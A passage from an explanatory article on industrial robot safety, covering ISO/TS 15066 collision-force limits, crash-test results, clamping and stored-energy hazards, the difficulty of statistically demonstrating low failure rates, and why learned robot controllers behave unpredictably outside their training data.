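For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The force limit is 140 newtons for sustained pressure and 280 newtons for a blow lasting less than half a second. The combined mass is 10.9 kg with the light arm and 37 kg with the heavy arm, which gives permitted speeds of 0.54 and 0.29 metres per second. The heavy arm has 33 times the effective mass, but its permitted speed is lower by less than half. The formula would still allow an infinitely heavy robot to move at 0.28 metres per second.

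The peak force of a free blow, one that doesn't pin the person against anything, rises in direct proportion to the robot's speed, so slowing the robot down reduces the force much more reliably than making it lighter. At the 250 millimetres per second that OSHA advises for programming, a free blow to the chest stays under 280 newtons for a robot of any mass. The slow speed also gives the programmer time to step aside.

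The force of a collision also depends on the stiffness of the body part struck. Inmotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide to the specification, lists stiffness values from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. At the same speed and combined mass, the force on the skull would be almost four times the force on the abdomen.

### When the person can't move away

A person trapped against a post can't recoil, so their effective mass is infinite. The term 1/m_human is then zero, and the combined mass equals the robot's full effective mass. The table shows the chest model's results for both arms at 2 metres per second.

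| | 15 kg effective mass | 500 kg effective mass |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy of the arm | 30 J | 1,000 J |
| Energy into the chest, free blow | 22 J | 74 J |
| Energy into the chest, clamped | 30 J | 1,000 J |
| Peak force, free blow | 1.0 kN | 1.9 kN |
| Peak force, clamped | 1.2 kN | 7.1 kN |

When the person is free to move, the heavy arm keeps most of its energy, and the person moves ahead of it at nearly the same speed. When the person is pinned against a post, all of the arm's energy goes into the chest. Pinning therefore makes the light arm's blow only slightly worse, but it nearly quadruples the heavy arm's force and makes the chest absorb more than 13 times as much energy.

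The last figure in the table isn't realistic, because at 25 newtons per millimetre, a force of 7.1 kilonewtons would compress the chest by 28 centimetres, which is more than the depth of most chests. Long before that, ribs break and tissue stops behaving like a simple spring. The model also leaves out the motors, which may keep pressing after the first impact.

With the same 280-newton limit, the light arm may move at 0.46 metres per second in the clamped case and the heavy one at 0.08. The limit for sustained pressure halves these speeds to 0.23 and 0.04. At 0.04 metres per second, the heavy arm would need 25 seconds to move one metre, which is too slow for any packing line.

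Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 because, for clamping, it lowers the force limit but still calculates the combined mass as though the person could recoil. The error is small for the light arm, where the formula gives 0.27 metres per second instead of 0.23. For the heavy arm it gives 0.15 instead of 0.04, nearly four times the correct speed. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022), in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, had already proposed extending the model to cover clamping. They work for the robot manufacturer ABB, so people in the industry know about the gap.

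Clamping limits slow down small robots too. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) applies the formula to two lightweight arms, with moving parts of about 30 and 20 kilograms, that might press an operator's hand against a table. The permitted speeds are 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second.

### Crash tests with robots

In the 2000s, Sami Haddadin and other researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) began testing robots the way the car industry tests cars. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes what the researchers believe were the first robot impact tests at a standard crash-test facility, which belonged to the German automobile club ADAC. A 14-kilogram arm, the DLR Lightweight Robot III, struck a seated crash-test dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Sensors in the dummy recorded the acceleration of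 the head, the forces in the neck and the compression of the chest. The group then tested three KUKA industrial robots, at first on a cheaper device that imitated the dummy's head.

For the head, they relied mainly on the Head Injury Criterion, a score from car testing. A computer goes through every interval of up to 36 milliseconds in the acceleration record, calculates the following quantity for each, and keeps the highest:

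duration in seconds × (mean acceleration in multiples of g)^2.5

The exponent gives a short, violent jolt more weight than a long, gentle push. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates cars for crash safety, classes a score of up to 650 as a very low level of injury.

All four robots stayed well inside that range at up to 2 metres per second. Surprisingly, the 235-kilogram and 2,350-kilogram robots scored almost the same. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the larger one scored only 246, according to Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*. When they had the larger robot kick a football at full speed, the ball landed two metres away.

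The explanation is the same as for the chest, but a head is much lighter. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that a robot with an effective mass of about 17 kilograms exerts 90% of the highest force that any robot could exert on a free head at the same speed. Being hit by a heavier robot is therefore much like running into a wall at that speed. Two metres per second is a fast walking pace, and walking into a wall at that pace is seldom fatal.

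A robot that stops when it detects a collision reacts too late to reduce the injury from a hard, fast blow. In the tests, the lightweight arm's blow to the head was over within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in its joints had risen much. Even when an acceleration sensor at the point of impact triggered the reaction, the injury scores didn't change, because the motors couldn't remove the arm's energy quickly enough. A soft covering does help, because it spreads the blow over a longer time.

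The researchers also let the lightweight arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. They saw no injuries.

### How far the reassuring results go

*Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts* concludes too broadly that it is wrong to expect heavy robots to deliver high impacts. Car tests are designed to separate life-threatening injuries from survivable ones, so a person with a broken face can have a low head-injury score. Haddadin and colleagues therefore also simulated fractures, using deliberately pessimistic values for bone stiffness. When the robot was heavy compared with the head, 0.5 to 1 metre per second was enough to fracture most bones of the face and skull. The forehead withstood about 2 metres per second.

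Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues found the chest more vulnerable than they had expected. In *The "DLR Crash Report"*, they tested the two largest robots at up to about 4 metres per second on a full dummy that was free to move. At top speed, both robots compressed the dummy's chest enough to reach a "very high" injury level, which the paper describes as potentially lethal. At 2 metres per second, the injury level for the largest robot had just passed from "very low" to "low". Neck forces also became dangerous above 4 metres per second, because the largest robot kept moving after the impact and dragged the head with it.

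According to the contact model, the chest may have fared worse because it has 40 kilograms behind it. It can't move away as quickly as a head, so the robot has longer to compress it. The blows to the chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds, compared with about 5 for the head. A robot needs an effective mass of about 170 kilograms to reach 90% of the highest possible force on a chest, compared with 17 kilograms for the head by the same calculation. The claim that extra mass matters little is therefore a good approximation for the head, but for the chest it holds only for much heavier machines.

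The group mostly simulated clamping, using measurements from the real robots, because physical tests could have destroyed the dummy. The next table shows the results for an upper jaw trapped against something solid. The jaw breaks at roughly 0.66 kilonewtons. Each simulated robot brakes as hard as it can after contact.

| Robot | Total mass | Effective mass in the impact tests | Simulated force on a clamped upper jaw at 2 m/s |
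|---|---|---|---|
| DLR Lightweight Robot III | 14 kg | 4 kg | 1.2 kN |
| KUKA KR3-SI | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN |

The saturation that protected a head that was free to move no longer occurs, and every robot would break the jaw, except the lightweight arm at 1 metre per second. As a demonstration, the researchers had the KR6 crack a coconut, which breaks at about the same force as a human forehead.

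The KR500's effective mass also shows a weakness in ISO's rule of thumb. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) describes the rule as conservative, meaning that it usually overestimates the mass. But half of this robot's entire weight is 1,175 kilograms, which is less than its effective mass. This is probably partly because the motors spin much faster than the joints, and the gears multiply the motors' resistance to a sudden stop. Zanella and colleagues point out that the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, and can be above or below the estimate. An error of this size hardly changes the calculated force of a free blow, but in clamping it changes the calculated energy by the same proportion.

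Partial trapping, in which something stops part of the body while the rest moves, is harder to assess. When the DLR group placed a low barrier behind the seated dummy and struck its head, the compression force in the neck was 670 newtons with a barrier 8 centimetres high and 1,296 newtons with one 16 centimetres high. Other measurements showed no such clear trend. A pallet or a conveyor edge behind someone's legs could have a similar effect.

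Light robots can also exert dangerous forces while moving slowly. When an arm is almost straight, a small torque at the elbow produces a very large force along the arm, much as straightening a nearly straight leg can shift heavy furniture. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rigid version of the lightweight robot could break a trapped person's jaw in this way. In the later dummy tests, the real arm didn't exceed the tolerances for head or chest, because the chest gave way or the robot reached its torque limit and stopped. Detecting the contact and retreating relieved the pressure quickly, so collision detection is useful for slow clamping, even though it doesn't help with a sudden blow to the head.

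### Pain limits and injury limits

A robot that exceeds the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 won't necessarily injure anyone. The limits are based largely on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. For short blows, the specification allows at least double the limit for sustained contact, since tissue tolerates brief loads better.

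The test on the DLR volunteer shows the gap between pain and injury. For an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the chest formula allows a speed of about 0.9 metres per second. The volunteer took blows to the chest at three times that speed without injury. The test involved only one volunteer and a very light robot, but the margin is large. Haddadin and colleagues had already criticised an earlier standard, the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, as unnecessarily restrictive and not based on biomechanics. It allowed robots to work beside people only at 0.25 metres per second or with similarly strict limits on power or force.

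There are still good reasons to base limits on pain. Researchers can measure the onset of pain in living volunteers, whereas most data on injury comes from corpses, dummies and reconstructed accidents. Zanella and colleagues note that these sources provide little information about mild injuries. A worker beside a robot might also be bumped several times in one shift, which would be unacceptable if each bump hurt badly, even without lasting damage. Pain limits are sensible for contact that people expect to happen. They are much less useful for judging a rare accident, because both a bruise and a crushed ribcage lie above the limit.

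According to the specification, its values for power and force limiting "are expected to evolve". Experimenters have since measured pain in actual impacts and distinguished the onset of pain from the most pain people will tolerate. But Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, warned that using new limits in the formula with the old stiffness values would produce incorrect tests and could put workers at serious risk. It began a follow-up study to determine new stiffness values from the same data.

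All of this assumes a blunt contact. Force spread over a palm-sized pad may only push someone, but the same force on the tip of a screwdriver will pierce the skin. ISO/TS 15066 therefore limits pressure as well as force. According to DGUV (2019), the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the ordinary force limit.

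Suppose the pressure limit is 200 newtons per square centimetre and the light arm holds a metal part with an exposed corner of 0.1 square centimetres. The permitted force is then 20 newtons instead of 280, and the permitted speed falls from 0.54 metres per second to about 0.04, even though the arm, its motors and its program are the same. Even this overstates the safe speed, because the calculation treats skin as a spring, and skin stops compressing like one when the corner cuts it. A manufacturer can make an arm safer with rounded edges and low weight, but whoever fits the gripper and chooses the workpiece can undo much of that benefit. For this reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" and treats only a complete application, including its tool and workpiece, as potentially collaborative.

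### Energy that stays in a switched-off robot

A robot can also injure someone even when its motors aren't driving it. The motors or brakes normally hold up the arm and its load, but a worn brake, or a mechanic who disconnects the wrong part, can let them fall. If 200 kilograms of arm and load drop half a metre, they release about 980 joules, nearly as much as the heavy arm carries at 2 metres per second.

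Many large arms also have a counterbalance, which is a weight, spring or gas cylinder that offsets gravity so that the motors don't have to. Compressed springs, full gas cylinders and compressed air all keep their energy when someone turns off the electricity. A ten-litre tank of air at seven times atmospheric pressure holds several thousand joules, some of which can drive a gripper shut or whip a loose hose around. Padlocking the power switch doesn't remove this energy, so a proper lockout also includes propping up raised parts, securing springs and releasing pressure.

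*Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) reports on a lawsuit against Tesla and the robot manufacturer FANUC by Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician who was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, in July 2023. The complaint alleges that the engineer was trying to remove the motor at the robot's base when the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force", threw Hinterdobler to the floor and knocked him unconscious. It attributes the movement to the arm's own power and to "the force of an approximately 8,000-pound counterbalance weight".

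The wording doesn't make clear whether 8,000 pounds was the mass of a weight or the force of a spring or cylinder. If it was a force, it equals about 36 kilonewtons and would do more than 1,000 joules of work over three centimetres. A motor at the base can help hold an arm against its counterbalance. If this one did, removing it without first securing the arm would release whatever force the motor had been holding back. This would fit the complaint's description, but the public accounts don't establish that it happened.

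Hinterdobler accuses Tesla of failing to make sure that the robot was "safely de-energized, secured, and stable", and FANUC of negligent design and inadequate instructions. Neither company had formally answered these allegations when Rohrlich's article appeared. Manufacturing Dive reports that Tesla later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that California's workers' compensation law bars such claims against an employer.

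Stored energy also makes it harder to free someone from a stopped robot. ISO 10218-2 has separate provisions for hazardous energy and for moving a robot without drive power. If an arm without a counterbalance has trapped a person from the side, releasing the shoulder brake may let it swing down and away, but if the arm is resting on top of them, releasing the brake may put its full weight on their chest.

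## Why is a low probability of failure not enough?

A robot arm that can crush a person's chest may still be acceptable if it hardly ever moves wrongly. To judge whether it is, a factory has to know not just the failure rate but also how bad the injury would be, how many such arms are running, and whether they tend to fail while someone is standing next to them. If failures are very rare, even the failure rate is hard to establish.

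### Equal failure rates, unequal risks

How dangerous a robot is depends on how much harm each failure does, as well as how often it fails. Suppose a small padded arm and a palletising arm hit workers at the same rate, say once in 100,000 hours of operation. The padded arm leaves a bruise, while the palletising arm kills the worker by crushing them against a post.

Insurance costs give a rough idea of how much injuries vary in severity. In the Ohio claims that Suresh and colleagues studied, the 917 minor claims cost an average of $816, while the six for permanent total disability averaged $677,737, about 830 times as much. But money is a poor measure of severity. The one death cost $154,863, less than a quarter of the average for permanent total disability, presumably because a disabled worker needs care and an income for decades.

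Engineers set stricter limits on failure where the injury would be worse. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, assigns each safety function a performance level, from a to e, based on how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. For example, a gate switch fails dangerously if it lets the robot run with the gate open, but not if it stops the robot for no reason.

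| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 to 100 million hours |

To find the level a function needs, engineers decide whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. If the other two answers stay the same, a serious injury raises the required level by two grades, for example from b to d, which lowers the highest permitted failure rate by a factor of 10 to about 33. But the method has only two classes of severity, so it treats a lost finger the same as a death.

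Earlier editions of the robot standard ISO 10218 required level d for all safety functions. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and instead lists levels for individual functions in an annex. The European Union recognised the new edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026.

Suppose a learned controller attempts 60 tasks an hour and succeeds at 99% of them, a higher rate than Google reported for its factory pilot. It still fails 0.6 times an hour. Level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the controller's failure rate is 600,000 times that limit.

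The comparison makes the controller look more dangerous than it is, because most of its failures are harmless, such as missed, dropped or crooked boxes, usually with nobody within reach. Performance levels count only dangerous failures, and only in functions designed to protect people. The controller would stay within the limit for level d only if fewer than one in 600,000 of its failures were dangerous. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, a dangerous failure would occur about every 17,000 hours. The success rate doesn't measure this share. Further training could raise the success rate from 99% to 99.9% by reducing the number of dropped boxes, without preventing any dangerous movements.

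### Many robots with the same program

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 robots, each of which runs for 4,000 hours a year and fails dangerously once in a million hours, on average. A factory with one of these robots would have a dangerous failure about once every 250 years. But the 10,000 robots together run for 40 million hours a year, so the manufacturer would see about 40 dangerous failures a year, or one every nine days. Not all of these would injure someone. A broken gate switch, for example, would injure someone only if they relied on it before a mechanic found the fault.

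Aviation has much stricter limits for the same reason. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

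Mechanical parts mostly wear out at different times, but robots that share a program also share its mistakes. If a supplier switches to a glossier plastic wrap, hundreds of warehouses may receive it in the same week. The fleet might still average 40 dangerous failures a year, but 30 of them could happen within days, before anyone has investigated the first. One software correction can repair every robot, but a bad one can spread just as quickly, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program.

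A natural remedy is to have several programs check each other. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through an example at NASA with three separately written programs that vote on each output. Each program errs once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two err at once. If p is the chance that one program errs, and errors are independent, then:

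chance of system failure per run ≈ 3 × p²

This comes to three in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test inputs. On average, a version was wrong on 0.07% of inputs, but different versions were wrong on the same inputs far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one vision system fails to see a clear plastic bottle, there is a good chance a second one will too. A backup is still worth having, but combining two programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours doesn't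 produce a system that fails only once in a million hours.

### When people and failures arrive together

A similar mistake is easy to make with people. Suppose an arm makes an unexpected motion once in 10,000 hours, and somebody is inside the fence 0.1% of the time, which is four hours in a 4,000-hour year. Multiplying the two gives one dangerous encounter in 10 million hours. But the correct formula is:

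rate of dangerous encounters = rate of unexpected motions × share of those motions that happen with a person inside

The share equals 0.1% only if the motions are no more likely when a person is present. The next table, whose figures are all illustrative, shows what happens if they are more likely.

| Unexpected motions that happen with a person inside | One dangerous encounter per | In a fleet running 40 million hours a year |
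|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independence) | 10 million hours | 4 a year |
| 1% | 1 million hours | 40 a year |
| 5% | 200,000 hours | 200 a year |
| 50% | 20,000 hours | 2,000 a year |

If half the unexpected motions happen while someone is clearing a fault, the rate is 500 times higher than simple multiplication gives. Half may be too high for most cells, but even at 5%, the estimate would be 50 times too low.

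A robot is probably much more likely to move unexpectedly when a worker is in the cell. A jam brings a worker in and also leaves the machine in a state that its programmer may not have planned for, with a box half out of place or a sensor covered. With a learned controller, the worker's presence can itself cause the unexpected motion if the training data contains no images of people in the cell. More than half the deaths in Layne's count happened during maintenance, which is consistent with this. But we can't use accident records to calculate what share of unexpected motions happen with a worker present, because nobody records the ones that happen in empty cells.

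Ordinary testing can easily miss such a connection. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and simultaneous failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no simultaneous failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would calculate a rate of simultaneous failure more than 300 times too low. Similarly, a robot cell could pass a year of trials in which workers came and went safely, because the trials did not include the one kind of jam that is dangerous to clear.

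### How much testing is enough?

If a robot has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, its chance of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn). When a test ends without a failure, the testers can rule out any rate that would have given such a good result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

95% upper bound = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

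To show that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, testers need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or nearly three and a half years for 100 robots. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Showing that the robot meets the strict end of level d, one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, would take 30 million hours without one.

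Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other direction and ask what a failure-free test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive:

chance of another s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

Here t is the length of the test so far. After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the observer should give only even odds of another 3 million without one. If a fleet of 10,000 robots then runs for 40 million hours in its first year, its chance of avoiding a dangerous failure that year is 3/43, or about 7%.

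Butler and Finelli apply the word "infeasibility" in their title to failure rates below one in 10 million hours, not to all low rates. Level d lies just above that, in a range they call moderate, so testing to that level is very expensive but possible. A fleet of 10,000 robots would cover 3 million hours in about four weeks. But the people working around those robots would be part of the test, and if the true rate were one in a million hours, they should expect about three dangerous failures before the test ended.

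Keeping conditions unchanged is harder than accumulating enough test hours. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that they know of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The test must therefore contain the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. If torn boxes appear only after a change of supplier, we can learn almost nothing about how a robot will handle them from three million hours of stacking intact ones.

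The program also has to stay the same during the test. Google DeepMind's latest robot model followed its predecessor after about four months, and in four months 100 robots running without a break would complete less than a tenth of the 3 million hours. The old version's results could give testers some confidence in the new one. But retraining can change any of a network's adjustable numbers, so testers would need a reason to believe that the new version is no worse in rare situations.

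Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini found in data from a command-and-control system that increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much testing. They also cite research on some large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

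Simulation can easily supply enormous numbers of test hours. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), but added that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up is trustworthy. For a robot, that depends partly on how accurately the simulator reproduces slipping cardboard and a worker leaning in at an odd angle. They also complained that other authors had credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, when in their view the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

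An engineer can reasonably claim level d for a gate interlock without centuries of testing because the interlock consists of a few switches and relays, and manufacturers have data on how often such parts fail. The engineer calculates a failure rate for the whole function from these data, the number of independent circuits and the share of faults that automatic checks catch. The calculation covers only parts that wear out or break. It doesn't cover design mistakes, but a circuit this simple is unlikely to have many.

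Neither half of that argument works for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers can't add a safety margin in the usual way either. A beam that holds two tonnes will also hold one, but a program that works in bright light and in near darkness may still fail at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a small change in a program's input can produce a completely different output, so success under harsh conditions doesn't guarantee success under mild ones.

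### Do robots prevent more injuries than they cause?

People also get hurt doing the work that robots take over. They strain their backs lifting boxes, breathe welding fumes and lose fingers in presses. A robot that takes over a dangerous job may reduce total harm even if it sometimes injures someone. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this argument for surgery, where human error is common enough that even a moderately dependable robot could lower the risk.

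Most studies of whether industrial robots make work safer suggest that they do. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American regions whose industries adopted robots at different rates between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.8). The study measured injuries per hour worked, so the result isn't simply due to robots leaving fewer people to injure. It had no injury counts for Germany, but the same kind of increase there reduced reported disability by 5% and physically demanding work by 4%.

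The direction of the American result is easier to believe than its size. If it applied to every worker in a region, each robot would prevent about nine injuries a year. At the usual American rate of about five injuries per 100 workers, that is the yearly total for about 175 workers, and few robots do the work of that many people. Part of the effect's size is explained by the surveyed workplaces being in high-hazard industries. The estimate probably also includes the effect of other improvements in regions that were modernising their factories.

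Robots may reduce injuries but increase deaths. In *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 33 American states from 1996 to 2010. They estimate that 10% more exposure to robots reduced nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but increased fatal ones by 1.3%. Over the whole period, this amounts to about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year. They value the avoided injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the additional deaths at $262 million to $516 million, so by their accounting the benefits outweighed the harm.

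Ang and colleagues suggest that robots striking people may explain part of the increase in deaths. If so, they probably explain only a small part. Layne counted fewer robot-related deaths in the entire country over 26 years than this estimate gives for a single year. Even if Layne missed nine out of ten, there would have been only about 16 a year. Vehicles account for nearly 60% of the estimated increase, while deaths involving machinery, the category that would include most stationary robots, hardly changed. Some workers may have moved from automated factories into more dangerous jobs, such as driving, but this is only a guess.

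Studies from elsewhere found fewer deaths as well as fewer injuries. In European manufacturing between 2011 and 2019, a 10% increase in robots was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries and 0.066% fewer deaths, according to *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths* (De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, 2025). The benefit appeared only in high-tech industries and in countries with strong protection for workers. But most injuries and deaths happen in low-tech manufacturing, according to the researchers' summary for the robot industry's trade body, *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?* *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that Chinese cities with more exposure to robots also had fewer accidents and deaths between 2013 and 2019, mainly because existing jobs became safer.

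Robots can also reduce one kind of injury while increasing another. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), those with robots had 40% fewer injuries that kept people off work but 77% more milder injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain. Workers in the robotic warehouses wrote online that, in some cases, they had to pick two to three times as many items.

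The opposing case is therefore strong for the robots factories have used so far. The national and European data end in 2019 or earlier, when almost all industrial robots ran fixed programs and most stood behind fences. We can't tell from them whether a powerful robot with a learned controller and no fence would have the same benefits.

### As far as reasonably practicable

A robot can prevent more injuries than it causes and still be needlessly dangerous. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers in many countries use a similar principle called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Broadly, an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This means comparing the robot with the precaution to the same robot without it, so the injuries the robot prevents elsewhere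 don't justify omitting a cheap safeguard.

Suppose a palletising cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing someone because a colleague restarts it while they are inside. A second reset button, which a worker has to press inside the cell before leaving, costs $3,000, lasts ten years and cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000. Over its life it prevents 0.0009 deaths on average, at a cost of about $3.3 million per death prevented. Ang and colleagues' figures imply a value of roughly $6 million to $12 million per life, so the button is worth buying even if the employer gives no extra weight to safety. A $500,000 redesign of the whole cell with the same effect would cost over $550 million per death prevented, and an employer could reasonably refuse it.

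Such a calculation requires an estimate of the risk, and for a learned controller in a changing workplace that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. Some precautions are worth taking across most of that range. For example, halving an arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, however often the arm moves wrongly.

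## Why do learned controllers act wrongly outside their training?

A learned controller can make a dangerous movement even if no part is broken and nobody made a programming mistake. Training fits the network's outputs to the data, but hardly constrains them for inputs far from the data. Similarly, a curve fitted to ten measurements passes close to all ten, but beyond the last one it may level off or shoot upwards, depending on the formula. A camera image consists of many thousands of values, so a new image can differ from the training images in many ways.

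### A motion for every input

If a forklift knocks the palletising cell's camera so that it points at the ceiling, the network still computes joint commands from the image. When a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so some action is always the most likely. Standing still is one of these actions, and it becomes likely only if the training examples make it so. The cell's 2,000 demonstrations all show someone stacking boxes, so if a person appears beside the conveyor, the most likely action may still be to reach for a box.

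In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) tested how a real robot arm responds when the object it is told to pick up is missing. They placed one object on a table, such as a ketchup bottle, and told the robot to put either that object or an absent one in a bin. They ran each combination of four objects 20 times. When the requested object was missing, all three policies they tested usually picked up whatever was there, often in more than 75% of runs. The researchers partly blame training data with no examples in which the right response is to leave the object alone.

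A robot that fails at an impossible task may still have attempted it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on 1,413 simulated tasks with a false premise, such as an instruction that contradicted itself or named an object that wasn't in the scene. The commanded motions were on average only 7% to 28% smaller than in valid versions of the same tasks. Even when the robot didn't complete the original task, its arm still made, on average, between 59% and 74% of its usual approach to the object. When instructed to check the premises first and hold back if they conflicted, π₀-FAST completed 21 percentage points fewer of the faulty tasks, but also 39 points fewer of the valid ones.

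Training can teach a policy to decline. Hou and colleagues mention a model that other researchers trained to detect false premises and reply with a correction. But this requires examples of situations in which the robot should decline, and nobody can collect them all.

### Cues that happened to go with success

Suppose the factory wants its palletising robot to stack sound boxes on the pallet and put torn ones in a reject bin. The demonstrators record the stacking with the camera on the left-hand post. A mechanic then moves the camera to the right-hand post, and they record the rejecting. In these recordings, the camera angle predicts the correct motion as well as the state of the cardboard does, and it is much easier to pick up from the image. If someone later moves the camera back to the left, the robot may stack torn boxes on the pallet, where they can collapse under the layers above.

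A learned controller can come to rely on a cue that happened to accompany a task in training, which researchers call shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately produced it on a real arm. They trained the robot policy π₀ on one object and instruction filmed from one viewpoint, and on a second object and instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the arm carried out the first instruction. The policy succeeded in 20% of these swapped tests. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, so that the viewpoint no longer indicated the task. The shortcut disappeared, and success rose to 75%.

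They also derived a formula for how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the viewpoint, goes together with the task when a dataset consists of two equal parts that have nothing in common:

strength of association = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has only one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the association is 1, so the task can be predicted perfectly from the viewpoint. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, mixed at random, C is 8 and the association falls to a third.

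Mixing conditions across tasks matters as much as varying them. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Collecting more data can therefore make this problem worse, for example if each shift at a factory records a different product under different lighting.

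A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million recorded robot runs, combines many datasets from separate laboratories, most with their own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, and all three reached for a Coke can instead. The spoon task and the Coke can task came from different parts of the collection.

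### Small errors that lead to strange places

A policy's own actions can also take it out of its training distribution. Suppose the gripper picks up a box two centimetres off centre. The box hangs at a slight angle, which never happened in the demonstrations because the demonstrators centred the gripper carefully. The policy is now less accurate and puts the box down crooked. The next box catches on the crooked box's edge, and after a few more boxes the stack is unlike any in the demonstrations.

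The classic analysis of this problem is by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound. A task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the human expert encounters, the policy chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε. A mistake is possible at each of the T steps, and it can spoil all the steps that remain, of which there are at most T. Over the whole task:

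extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T × ε × T = T²ε

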